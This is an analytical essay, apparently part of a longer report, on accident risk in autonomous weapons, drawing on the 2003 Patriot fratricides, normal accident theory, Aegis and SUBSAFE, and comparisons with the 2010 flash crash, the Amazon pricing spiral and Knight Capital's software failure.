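Human control also has a poor record. CNA (2018), a research organization that works for the US Navy, reported that fratricide accounted for 17 percent of American casualties in major combat operations in Iraq in 2003. It concluded that requiring a person to approve each shot would not eliminate the risk to civilians, and that armed forces had done better by moving some important decisions earlier in planning.

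CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* judged that the common concerns about these weapons involved little real risk of fratricide or civilian casualties. One reason was the state of the technology, which has changed a great deal since 2018. The other was that critics overlook the larger process in which armed forces use weapons, which includes other checks. The second reason still matters here, since a commander might refuse to send fifty unsupervised drones over friendly troops. But that restraint comes from how people use the weapon, and a commander under enough pressure could abandon it.

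Scharre offered no failure rates and urged officials to distrust their own confidence in any estimate of them. He quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, who found after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. If estimates for an autonomous weapon also differed by a factor of a thousand, that uncertainty would far exceed the 25-to-1 difference in the drone example.

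## Why does the report say such accidents cannot be ruled out?

Scharre distrusted estimates of failure rates because he accepted normal accident theory, which the American sociologist Charles Perrow set out in his book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that parts are linked so closely that one failure spreads before anyone can react. By "normal" he meant that people should expect such accidents, even if they happen rarely.

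The textbook example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that helped cool the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically, but someone had left a valve closed, so no water got through. A repair tag for other equipment hid the light that would have shown this. The reactor shut down, but its core was still hot, and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let off steam, as designed, but then stuck open. Its indicator light also failed, and cooling water kept escaping.

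The failures that set off the accident took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one, and they made some mistakes in the meantime. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost $1 billion. Any one of these faults would have been easy to prevent or fix, but together they left the operators guessing at what was wrong in a control room with some 2,000 alarms.

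Scharre thought modern weapons had the same two properties. A weapon's software, its crew, other radars nearby and the weather can combine in unexpected ways. If the weapon fires without waiting for approval, it can launch moments after misidentifying a target. Unlike a power plant, where everyone is trying to prevent accidents, a weapon also faces an enemy looking for ways to cause one.

Testing reduces the danger but cannot remove it. Scharre reports in *Army of None*, his 2018 book on autonomous weapons, that the F-35 fighter runs on 24 million lines of code, and that the most rigorous testing has reduced software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines. At those rates the F-35 would have between 2,400 and 12,000 errors. Most may never matter, but testers cannot try every combination of conditions that might expose one, or test for situations they haven't imagined.

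Backup systems have limits as well, because one event can defeat several safeguards that look independent. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut off the main power, and the tsunami flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators. John Borrie, the UN researcher whose work influenced the 2016 report, told Scharre that even with long experience, people had never managed to run reactors, airliners or spacecraft without errors. He saw no reason for autonomous weapons to be different.

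### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The main military example in the 2016 report is the Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Patriots destroyed two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The system needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. Crews can set different modes for different kinds of threat.

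*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the firing logic of the Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where it is far easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot from the late 1970s and later led the Army's effort to learn from the shootdowns.

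When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a person to manage each step of an interception. There were stories of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no Patriot hit one, and the Army left the war with great confidence in the system. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against this reliance on automation, but could not persuade the people who designed the system and its training.

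The first shootdown, which Scharre dates to 24 March 2003, destroyed a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The battery that fired had outdated equipment and could not connect to the network that would have given it data from other radars, and its crew had only a radio. Earlier that night an American soldier had thrown a grenade into a command tent at a nearby base, and the battery had sent soldiers to guard its perimeter. That left only a 22-year-old lieutenant just out of training and two enlisted soldiers in the command trailer.

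The Tornado should have been broadcasting an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which marks an aircraft as friendly, but it was not. The crew may have switched the signal off over Iraq, or the power supply may have failed. The Patriot's computer then classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The lieutenant radioed other units to ask whether they could see the missile. None could, but their radars might not have been in a position to detect it. Even a working IFF signal would not have helped, because nobody had loaded the necessary codes into the battery's computers.

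The crew had seconds to decide, and the supposed missile seemed to be heading for their own radar. They approved the shot, which killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant Dave Williams. The next day an American F-16 fired a HARM at another Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. The missile wrecked the radar but hurt nobody.

The Army then ordered crews to use the semi-automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles and to keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone readied the launchers. But the batteries stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles.

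On 2 April a Patriot unit north of Kuwait detected what appeared to be an incoming ballistic missile, but there was no missile. The units supporting the advance were, unusually, spread out in a line along the highway to Baghdad, and interference between their radars had probably created a false track. The tactical director, who was overseeing several batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. Because they were in that mode, a launcher fired once it was ready.

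Two missiles flew to the place where the radar had put the target and switched on their seekers, which found a US Navy F/A-18C Hornet. The Hornet's IFF signal was working, and the Patriot's radar had correctly shown it as an aircraft, but neither affected the missiles already in flight. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, saw the missiles coming, reported them over the radio and tried to evade them, but they killed him.

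CNA gives a different version, in which the Patriot misidentified the Hornet as a ballistic missile and an operator approved the shot despite information to the contrary. The difference is important because in CNA's version a person had the chance to refuse, while in Hawley's the person giving the order did not realize that it would launch anything. Hawley's account is probably the better one, since it is more detailed and he worked on the Army's response. Scharre's account is much like Hawley's, but it is not independent confirmation because he drew on correspondence with Hawley.

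### Were they normal accidents?

Scharre calls the shootdowns a normal consequence of operating such a system, and in his book he even calls them inevitable. The evidence supports that description better for the Hornet than for the Tornado.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and summarized its findings in January 2005. In the passages that Scharre quotes, the task force found that IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Its members were puzzled that such a well-known weakness had never been permanently fixed. Army testers had also discovered that the Patriot could confuse aircraft with anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or taught crews about it.

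The Tornado case is a poor example of an unforeseeable accident because testers had already found the fault. The crew died because known weaknesses happened to coincide, and Scharre accepts that greater vigilance could have prevented it. The Hornet case is closer to Three Mile Island. An unusual layout of radars probably created the false track, a new safety procedure misled the director, and an aircraft happened to be where the seekers were searching. That sequence would have been very hard to predict.

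Hawley called both shootdowns "incidents waiting to happen". An officer on the Army's investigating team told him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything. But Hawley's explanation differs from Perrow's. He blames the Army for naively trusting the automation and for reducing its crews' experience and training after 1991. He argues that an inadequately trained crew turns an automated system into a fully automated one, whatever mode it is in. If he is right, better training and more experienced crews would prevent many such accidents, whereas on Perrow's view they would only make the accidents rarer.

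Army investigators also criticized Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question". That is somewhat unfair to the lieutenant, who did ask other units what they could see. The investigation cleared her of wrongdoing, but the Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missiles after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight, since the crew could not have been certain that the target was a friendly aircraft.

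### How rare were the errors?

Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft, a rate that Army investigators called "unacceptable". The other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the task force judged the Patriot a substantial success in that role. In his book, Scharre adds the F-16 incident, which raises the figure to three of 12, or 25 percent. But no Patriot fired in that incident, so two of 11 better measures how often Patriots shot at the wrong target.

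The rate is very different when measured against the number of opportunities for error. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the initial phase of the war, and about 60 Patriot batteries were in the field. The task force put the number of possible encounters between them "in the millions". If every battery had one chance to misjudge every sortie, there would have been 60 × 41,000 = 2.46 million opportunities for error.

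With so many opportunities, even a tiny chance of error can make an accident likely. If each encounter has the same independent chance *p* of a shootdown, the chance of at least one in *n* encounters is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a *p* of one in a million and 2.46 million encounters, this is about 91 percent. Scharre compares it to a lottery, in which each player is almost certain to lose but somebody wins.

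The Patriot's two shootdowns imply an error rate of about one in 1.2 million, which shows how reliable it was. An error rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about 246 shootdowns.

That estimate is very rough. Many aircraft never came within range of most batteries, so 2.46 million may be far too high. If the true number were a tenth of that, the actual rate would have been about 1 in 123,000, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still have produced about 25 shootdowns. Two events are also too few to measure a rate precisely. Even if 2.46 million is right, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 10 million to 1 in 340,000.

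The number of shootdowns also doesn't measure how often the Patriot's computer misidentified aircraft, because it may have done so many times without anyone firing. The errors were probably not independent either. The battery that hit the Tornado had no IFF codes loaded, so it could not have recognized the signal of any friendly aircraft that approached it. The danger can therefore be high in a few places even when the average across the whole force is low, and such clustering would make mass fratricide possible.

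The word "inevitable" can also mislead because an accident that is almost certain over enough encounters may be unlikely over fewer. At one shootdown per 1.2 million encounters, a force that had only 10,000 encounters would have less than a one percent chance of an accident. A commander cannot use Perrow's theory to predict whether the accident will come this year or long after the weapon has left service. The same formula applies to people, who also make rare mistakes given enough opportunities. The theory is more useful as a warning that nobody can know *p* in advance, because the dangerous combinations are the ones nobody has thought of.

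### Did people prevent something worse?

People took part in both shootdowns, so neither shows what a weapon would do on its own. Scharre argues that operators prevented more such accidents by quickly regaining control once it was clear that the system was not working properly. A Patriot that nobody could observe or stop might have shot down far more friendly aircraft.

This claim is counterfactual. Scharre concedes that the events behind the Hornet's loss were so unusual that they probably would not have recurred. His argument depends on the Tornado's loss, because an aircraft without a working IFF signal could easily have approached another battery from a similar angle. He points to the F-16 incident the next day and to training exercises in which Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft. This is reasonable evidence that the conditions could recur, but it does not show how many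 aircraft would have been lost.

The events of that night also fit his account less well than he suggests. The lieutenant and her crew had hit a friendly aircraft, but they finished their shift believing they had destroyed a missile. Others began to work out the truth after sunrise, when the Tornado was missing. The following night, the same battery fired at a real ballistic missile and hit it. The crew had a part in approving each shot, but this did not lead them to notice the error. Commanders made the correction later by changing the rules for every battery.

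Nine days after the Tornado's loss, the new rules contributed to the second shootdown, because having the launchers on standby made it seem safe to order them to ready. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission, so the order in effect took the Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, no more missiles came, and the Patriots did not fire again during the war.

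Commanders could have imposed similar restrictions on an autonomous Patriot, provided that soldiers stayed close enough to switch it off. So the case gives only limited support to the claim that approving each shot prevents a cascade. It more strongly supports the broader point that somebody has to discover the error and be able to reach the weapon. Nobody could do this with a distant drone that has lost contact with its base, and the harm would depend on the drone's damage potential.

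### Organizations that rarely fail

Some organizations run complex and dangerous systems with very few accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organizations, and common examples are American air traffic control and the flight decks of US aircraft carriers. Their people are highly trained, constantly alert to possible failures, and quick to learn from near misses. Researchers who study them argue that, under the right conditions, organizations can largely avoid normal accidents.

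One of the best examples is SUBSAFE, the safety program the US Navy created for its submarines after losing the USS Thresher in 1963. Inspectors check every safety-critical component at installation and again at every later inspection or repair. Any departure from the specifications must be corrected, or approved by a suitable authority, before the submarine can continue operating.

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. At that rate, it would have lost about 13 more by 2003, when a rear admiral told Congress that the Navy had never lost a submarine with SUBSAFE certification. It did lose USS Scorpion, which had not been certified, in 1968, with all 99 men aboard. Submarines also improved in other ways over the century, so SUBSAFE may not be the only reason for the better record. Still, the record is hard to reconcile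 with a belief that catastrophic accidents in such systems must keep happening.

Scharre looked for the same discipline in a weapon and found it in Aegis, the Navy's shipboard defense system. He visited its training center in Dahlgren, Virginia, which Captain Pete Galluch commanded. Only one of Aegis's four basic settings, Auto-Special, allows it to fire without further human action. Crews can apply different settings to different threats. Months before a deployment, a ship's officers and senior sailors write rules for how the system should respond to the threats they expect, and the captain approves the rules.

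When the ship arrives in its area of operations, the crew tests the rules with the weapons physically disconnected to see whether anything there might cause an unwanted launch. No electrical current can reach the missiles unless someone inserts and turns the key that controls the firing circuit.

Galluch's team showed Scharre how this worked in a simulator. In manual mode, they launched a missile in under a minute. In Auto-Special, the launch took a few seconds, but only after an officer had turned the key, and he turned it back as soon as the missile had launched. Finally, they let the system fire by itself, then destroyed the missile in flight.

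Scharre thought the main difference between Aegis and the Patriot of 2003 was who had decided what the automation should do. Aegis crews wrote the rules themselves and understood them, while Patriot crews used rules that designers had written years earlier and did not fully understand them. Galluch was also more experienced. He had served for 18 years, on three other Aegis ships, before he took command of one, whereas the lieutenant who approved the shot at the Tornado had just finished training.

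The Navy learned some of this from a disaster on 3 July 1988, when the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, in the middle of a gun battle with Iranian boats, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The airliner was on its normal route and broadcasting an IFF signal, but the crew confused it with an Iranian fighter that took off from the same airport at about the same time. Scharre blames human error and thinks more automation might have helped, since a system following well-written rules should not have fired on that aircraft.

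When Scharre wrote the book, Aegis ships had gone nearly 30 years without a similar accident. Then, in December 2024, USS Gettysburg, also an Aegis cruiser, shot down an American jet over the Red Sea. Both accidents happened during combat. Scharre had limited his praise to safe operation "at least during peacetime", and that caution now looks justified.

Hawley doubts that the Army could match even the peacetime record. In an interview for the book, he said Aegis crews use their system every day at sea and learn from the results, while Patriot crews train in a "sham environment" that makes few demands on them. The Army judges Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they have ready, so a commander who makes the training harder risks having too few. A general described the job to Hawley's organization as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley thinks people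 are very bad at watching an automated system for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment.

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because nobody has a stronger reason to avoid accidents than the people who guard them. The political scientist Scott Sagan began the study that became *The Limits of Safety* expecting high-reliability theory to explain why no nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident. But he found a long series of close calls, and reluctantly came to agree with Perrow. In 1979, for example, a training tape left in a computer at NORAD, the North American air defense command, convinced officers for a time that a Soviet attack had begun.

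A close call can support either theory. An optimist will say that the safeguards worked, because other radars showed no missiles and nobody fired. Sagan replies that armed forces want nuclear weapons that are always ready and never go off by mistake, but cannot fully achieve both. Autonomous weapons present a similar conflict, because they must attack the enemy reliably and never attack anyone else.

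Neither theory implies that accidents can be eliminated. The theories differ on how far people can reduce the accident rate, and the example of SUBSAFE suggests that it can be very low. But in all these successful organizations, people remain involved at every stage, and with Aegis, someone keeps a hand on the key. Scharre therefore doubts that fully autonomous weapons could reach the same standard in war.

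### CNA's case that the fears are exaggerated

The 2018 CNA report by Lawrence Lewis argues that the public debate focuses on the wrong dangers. It compares the debate to a safety drive at BP, in which the chief executive made employees put lids on their coffee cups three years before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded.

CNA saw little real risk of fratricide or civilian casualties in four fears: that AI will destroy humanity, that autonomous weapons are inherently unlawful, that nobody will be accountable for what they do, and that they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. It argued that many such fears assume a machine with general intelligence and a will of its own, which CNA considered a distant prospect in 2018.

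CNA thought critics overlook the larger process, which contains several checks. Commanders plan operations and set rules of engagement, lawyers review new weapons, and testers must approve them before use. The average American weapons program takes more than seven years to produce a usable system, partly because of such checks. CNA also described how international forces in Afghanistan reduced the civilian casualties they caused. Analysts studied several hundred incidents, identified the main causes, and recommended changes in tactics and training.

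CNA's report is much closer to Scharre's than its verdict on the four common fears suggests. None of those fears is the accident that Scharre describes, and several of the risks CNA did take seriously were ones he had raised. It worried that there might be no human operator to override a mistake, that existing tests do not suit software whose behavior is hard to predict, and that operators might trust a system too much, as happened with the Patriot. It also warned that a breakdown in communication with autonomous systems could lead to unintended escalation between countries.

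The Patriot case supports Scharre on the remaining disagreement. The system had no general intelligence, yet its errors contributed to the deaths of three friendly airmen. The larger process also had chances to correct the problems before the war. Testers had seen the Patriot misclassify aircraft, exercises had exposed the weakness of IFF, and Hawley had written his warning 11 years earlier, but the Army still went to war with these problems unsolved. The improvement in Afghanistan depended on studying hundreds of separate incidents over several years, and a flaw that struck a whole fleet in one afternoon would leave no time for such study.

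The larger process responded after 2003, as CNA would expect. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the shootdowns. In 2017, Hawley agreed that crews now learned to question the system and practiced on similar incidents, but said their training had not become much longer.

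## What does the stock-market comparison show, and where does it break down?

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 involved no automated opponent, and no war had provided an example of rival machines reacting to each other. The CNAS writers therefore looked to finance, where competing firms' programs had traded against one another for years, and especially to the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

### What happened on 6 May 2010

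Two American regulators investigated the crash: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market. Their staffs published the standard account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, on 30 September 2010. The commissions themselves expressed no view on the findings.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000, and investors used it to bet on the whole stock market or to insure against a fall. Prices had been falling since the morning. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) attributed investors' nervousness largely to worsening economic news from Europe. He wrote that sellers were having trouble finding buyers by mid-afternoon.

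At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it owned. Press reports identified the company as Waddell & Reed. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of all E-mini trading in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale would take.

High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts. These firms use very fast programs to profit from tiny price changes, and they rarely hold what they buy for long. When they resold the contracts, trading volume rose, and the fund's program sold faster because its rate depended on volume. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) treats this loop as the core of the official explanation. Meanwhile, other firms bought E-minis cheaply and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall from the futures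 market to the stock market.

By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. At that moment, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, automatically paused trading for five seconds to prevent a cascade of further falls. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) calculated in *The Flash Crash* that the E-mini fell 5.1 percent in the 13 minutes before the pause and rose 6.4 percent in the 23 minutes after it.

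Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Small investors had left standing orders to sell if a price dropped below a set level, and these orders now reached a market with few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most securities were trading at sensible prices again, and the exchanges later canceled the most extreme trades.

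Velez-Green and Scharre both wrote that the market lost nearly 10 percent within minutes. According to SEC slides (2010), the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down 9.16 percent at its lowest point, and the S&P 500 was down 8.58 percent. But those figures include losses from earlier in the day. Judging by the E-mini, the sudden part of the crash was closer to 5 percent than to 10.

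### Who or what caused it?

In his April 2015 Defense One article, Velez-Green presented an unintended interaction between the fund's program and those of the high-frequency traders as the settled cause. He also wrote that the fund had set its program to sell as fast as possible, which doesn't quite match the official account, in which the program was set to sell at 9 percent of trading volume. Such a program sells slowly in a quiet market and becomes dangerous when other people's trading speeds up.

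About a week after his article appeared, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based in London, with manipulating the E-mini. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao's method was layering. His program placed large sell orders at several prices above the market and kept moving them so that nobody would buy. The orders made it look as if many people wanted to sell.

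Treasury & Risk's *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (2015) reports that on the day of the crash these orders totaled about $200 million and that Sarao replaced or modified them 19,000 times before canceling them. According to the criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, they made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders in the E-mini between 11:17 a.m. and 1:40 p.m. The price fell 3.61 percent over that period. Sarao made about $879,000 that day.

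Sarao probably did not set off the crash directly, because that cycle of orders ended 52 minutes before the mutual fund began to sell. The CFTC (2015) claimed only that he contributed to an imbalance between buy and sell orders, which in turn contributed to the conditions for the crash. *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao* quotes the agency's expert witness, Terrence Hendershott, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, as agreeing about the imbalance, but he attributes to "the regulators" the claim that such conditions drove buyers away.

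In a settlement announced by the CFTC (2016), Sarao admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days between April 2010 and March 2014, including the day of the crash. A legal commentary, *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*, argues against the CFTC that if Sarao behaved the same way on so many days, his behavior cannot explain why the market crashed on one of them. This is a good argument that spoofing alone does not crash a market, but spoofing may still have done more harm than usual on an afternoon when buyers were already scarce.

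The official report cannot settle the matter, because its investigators never looked for spoofing. James Moser, who oversaw the work as the CFTC's acting chief economist in 2010, told Treasury & Risk that his staff had the complete record of orders but had not considered spoofing at all.

The best evidence about the high-frequency traders comes from Kirilenko and colleagues, who had data on every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts involved. They concluded that high-frequency trading did not cause the crash but made it worse. When offers to buy at the current price are nearly used up, a fast firm sells to the last of those buyers and then posts its own orders at the next price down. Slower traders who were about to sell must accept the lower price. In a calm market this happens in both directions and the effects roughly cancel out, but when most traders are selling, it speeds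 up the fall.

Their finding is not fully independent of the official report, which relied partly on an early version of their paper. All four researchers had also worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. They could not directly measure how much the fast firms' behavior discouraged other traders from staying in the market, because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after they published their first results.

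In February 2016, after Sarao had been charged, Scharre called the official explanation of the crash "highly disputed" and thought that several factors had probably combined, as in other normal accidents. He said only that automated trading had at least made the crash worse, perhaps through unexpected interactions between rival programs and perhaps through manipulation.

That cautious version suggests that machines could widen a conflict already under way, but it gives little support to the idea that they could start a war in calm conditions. On 6 May the market was already under strain, and a person had decided to sell $4.1 billion of contracts.

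### Two booksellers and a feedback loop

The Amazon price spiral that Velez-Green described is much easier to analyze, because only two programs took part and each followed a single rule. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a member of Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper priced at $1,730,045.91.

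The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) names the sellers of the new copies as profnath and bordeebook. Profnath's program set its price slightly below bordeebook's, and bordeebook's program set its price about 27 percent above profnath's. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) gives the exact multipliers as 0.9983 and 1.27059. If profnath charges *P*, bordeebook charges 1.27059 × *P*, and profnath responds with 0.9983 × 1.27059 × *P*, or about 1.268 × *P*. After *n* rounds, profnath's price is roughly *P* × 1.268ⁿ.

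From an illustrative $100, profnath's price passes $1,000 after ten rounds and $125,000 after 30. It passes $23 million on the 52nd.

Each rule can make sense by itself. Undercutting a competitor by a fraction of a percent is ordinary business. A seller might reasonably charge 27 percent more because it has excellent reviews, or because it has no copy and plans to buy the competitor's if an order comes in. But together the rules make prices rise without limit when the product of their multipliers is greater than one. If bordeebook had charged only 0.1 percent more than profnath, the product would have been about 0.9993 and both prices would have slowly fallen.

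The spiral is a poor example of machines acting too fast for people to stop them, though. Eisen followed the prices from 8 to 18 April 2011. When profnath's price was $1.73 million, bordeebook's would have been about $2.2 million, and ten more rounds of repricing would have raised it to the peak of $23.7 million. If Eisen first saw the listing at the start of that period, the programs were changing their prices about once a day. At that pace, the climb from $100 would have taken more than seven weeks. The sellers had time to stop it but weren't watching, and it ended when profnath noticed.

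The same test applies to the mutual fund's program. Each contract it sold added to the volume of trading, and the program then sold 9 percent of that added volume. If every contract traded only once, selling one would lead the program to sell 0.09 more, then 0.0081 more, and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.09), or about 1.1 contracts, and the loop would end almost at once. If instead each contract the program sold led to *k* trades as other firms passed it along, the total would be 1 ÷ (1 − 0.09*k*). With *k* at five, that is about 1.8 contracts. Once *k* exceeds about 11, each round of selling is larger than the last until the program has nothing left to sell.

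This account is simplified, since frightened investors were also trading for their own reasons. But it shows why the fund's program could not have accelerated out of control by itself. The outcome depended on how quickly other firms resold what they bought, which the fund could not have known in advance. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, E-mini volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

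### Knight Capital's runaway software

People who warn about automated trading often mention Knight Capital alongside the flash crash. Knight was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a software error that lasted 45 minutes. The SEC set out the details in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

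The error was in the system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight was adding code to it for a New York Stock Exchange program that began that day. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the system's eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a switch that had once turned Power Peg on, so orders meant for the new code activated Power Peg on that server.

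Power Peg had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counting step elsewhere without retesting Power Peg. When Power Peg ran again, it could not detect that an order was complete. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 trades a second.

Knight's staff had several chances to stop it. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but they didn't normally read such messages when they arrived. Senior staff noticed a large position building up when trading began, but their monitoring tool raised no alarm, did not display the firm's limits and could not cut off orders. While technicians searched for the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly,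 which reactivated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight's failure closely resembles a runaway gun, which keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger. The faulty software would have sent its orders regardless of how other firms' programs responded. The losses depended on how fast the software traded and how long people took to stop it, two elements of damage potential. When the staff's repair spread one server's fault to the other seven, identical machines failed together, as they would in mass fratricide.

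Knight's case also shows how two safeguards can fail. Knight had installed the new code in stages over several days, but this did not reveal the fault because the orders that triggered it did not arrive until 1 August. It also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but nobody had connected the limit to the software that sent the orders, so the account kept growing past $2 million. A weapon would have to stop firing when it ran out of ammunition, even if a similar software limit failed.

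The Knight case is weak evidence for flash war and may even count slightly against it. Knight's orders made up over half the trading in 37 stocks and moved their prices by more than 10 percent. Hundreds of other firms' programs were active at the time, yet no general crash followed, so a severe malfunction in one firm's software does not always set off its competitors' programs.

### What carries over to weapons

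Trading firms hide their software from competitors, as armed forces do, so in both cases the interactions between rival systems go untested. Scharre saw that making a system predictable would not solve this, because an opponent who can predict its responses can exploit them. War could be worse than the market because trading programs interact every working day, which lets firms study the results and adjust, whereas two countries' autonomous weapons might first interact in the middle of a crisis.

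The comparison also applies to manipulation. Sarao's false orders exploited other traders' habit of reading the order book, which is what Scharre means by behavioral hacking. A military equivalent might be a burst of fake radar signals that leads an automated defense to open fire. The signals could come from one of the two opponents, or from a third country or armed group that wants them to fight. Sarao's confession makes manipulation one of the better-supported parts of the comparison, although his effect on the crash is uncertain.

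The comparison is less straightforward on speed. High-frequency programs trade in thousandths of a second, and no person can review each decision. But the crash built up over 13 minutes, and the mutual fund's program ran for about 20, so it was still selling after the price had begun to recover. Someone at the fund had time to switch it off. But people that afternoon couldn't explain what they were seeing, and without an explanation it is hard to know whether stopping a program will help or do harm. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had the same difficulty and only seconds to resolve it.

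Supervision was weak in all three financial cases, for different reasons. The booksellers were not paying attention, Knight's staff were looking at a screen that did not show what they needed to know, and traders on 6 May faced events too fast for them to understand. Scharre compares the people overseeing the stock market to the distracted passenger in his example of a speeding self-driving car. The comparison fits Knight better than it fits the booksellers, who had weeks to intervene.

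### Where war is different

A battlefield differs from a market in several ways, some of which could let a runaway exchange go further and others of which could limit it.

| Difference | In the market | Between armed forces | Effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared exchange | Every E-mini order passes through one exchange, which keeps a full record | Each side has only its own sensors and records | Worse |
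| Authority to halt | The exchange can stop everyone at once | Nobody commands both sides | Worse |
| Reversibility | Exchanges can cancel trades, and prices can recover | Nobody can undo deaths or sunken ships | Worse |
| Effect of withdrawing | Fewer buyers, so prices fall further | Fewer shots, so the fighting eases | Safer |
| Ammunition | Orders cost almost nothing to send or cancel | Each shot uses up a limited stock | Safer |
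| Travel time | Thousandths of a second | Often minutes | Safer |
| Who decides the outcome | Trades set the price directly | Governments choose whether to fight on | Usually safer |

Scharre emphasized that war, unlike the stock market, has no referee who can call a "time out". Later in 2010, regulators extended circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast, to individual stocks. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* gives the trigger as a move of 10 percent or more within five minutes. The breakers contain the damage from sudden falls but do not prevent them. Scharre reports that a handful trip on an average day, and that more than 1,000 did so on one day in August 2015.

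Even in a market, a halt works only under favorable conditions. The five-second pause on 6 May applied to everyone trading E-minis but not to individual shares, some of which kept falling. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the regulators thought the pause had worked well that day but might be too short if important news broke. The pause also succeeded because the underlying companies had not changed, so investors had good reason to buy once they had a moment to look. Software stopped the trading, since no person could have weighed the decision in time, which makes the pause an awkward model for the "human circuit breakers" that the CNAS writers wanted in weapons.

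The lack of a shared record may matter almost as much as the lack of a referee. Regulators had data on every E-mini order and could question the firms involved, yet experts still disagreed about the causes years later. After a clash between autonomous weapons, each government would have only its own records and might have to judge within hours whether the other had attacked on purpose.

Another difference makes war look safer than the comparison implies. Prices fall in a market crash largely because buyers disappear, as they did on 6 May. Programs that shut down when conditions looked strange protected their owners but deepened the fall. A flash war would involve too much activity, so a weapon that stopped firing when it met something unfamiliar would help to slow the escalation. Weapon designers therefore have a safe default that designers of trading programs lack, provided that a weapon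 can survive without firing.

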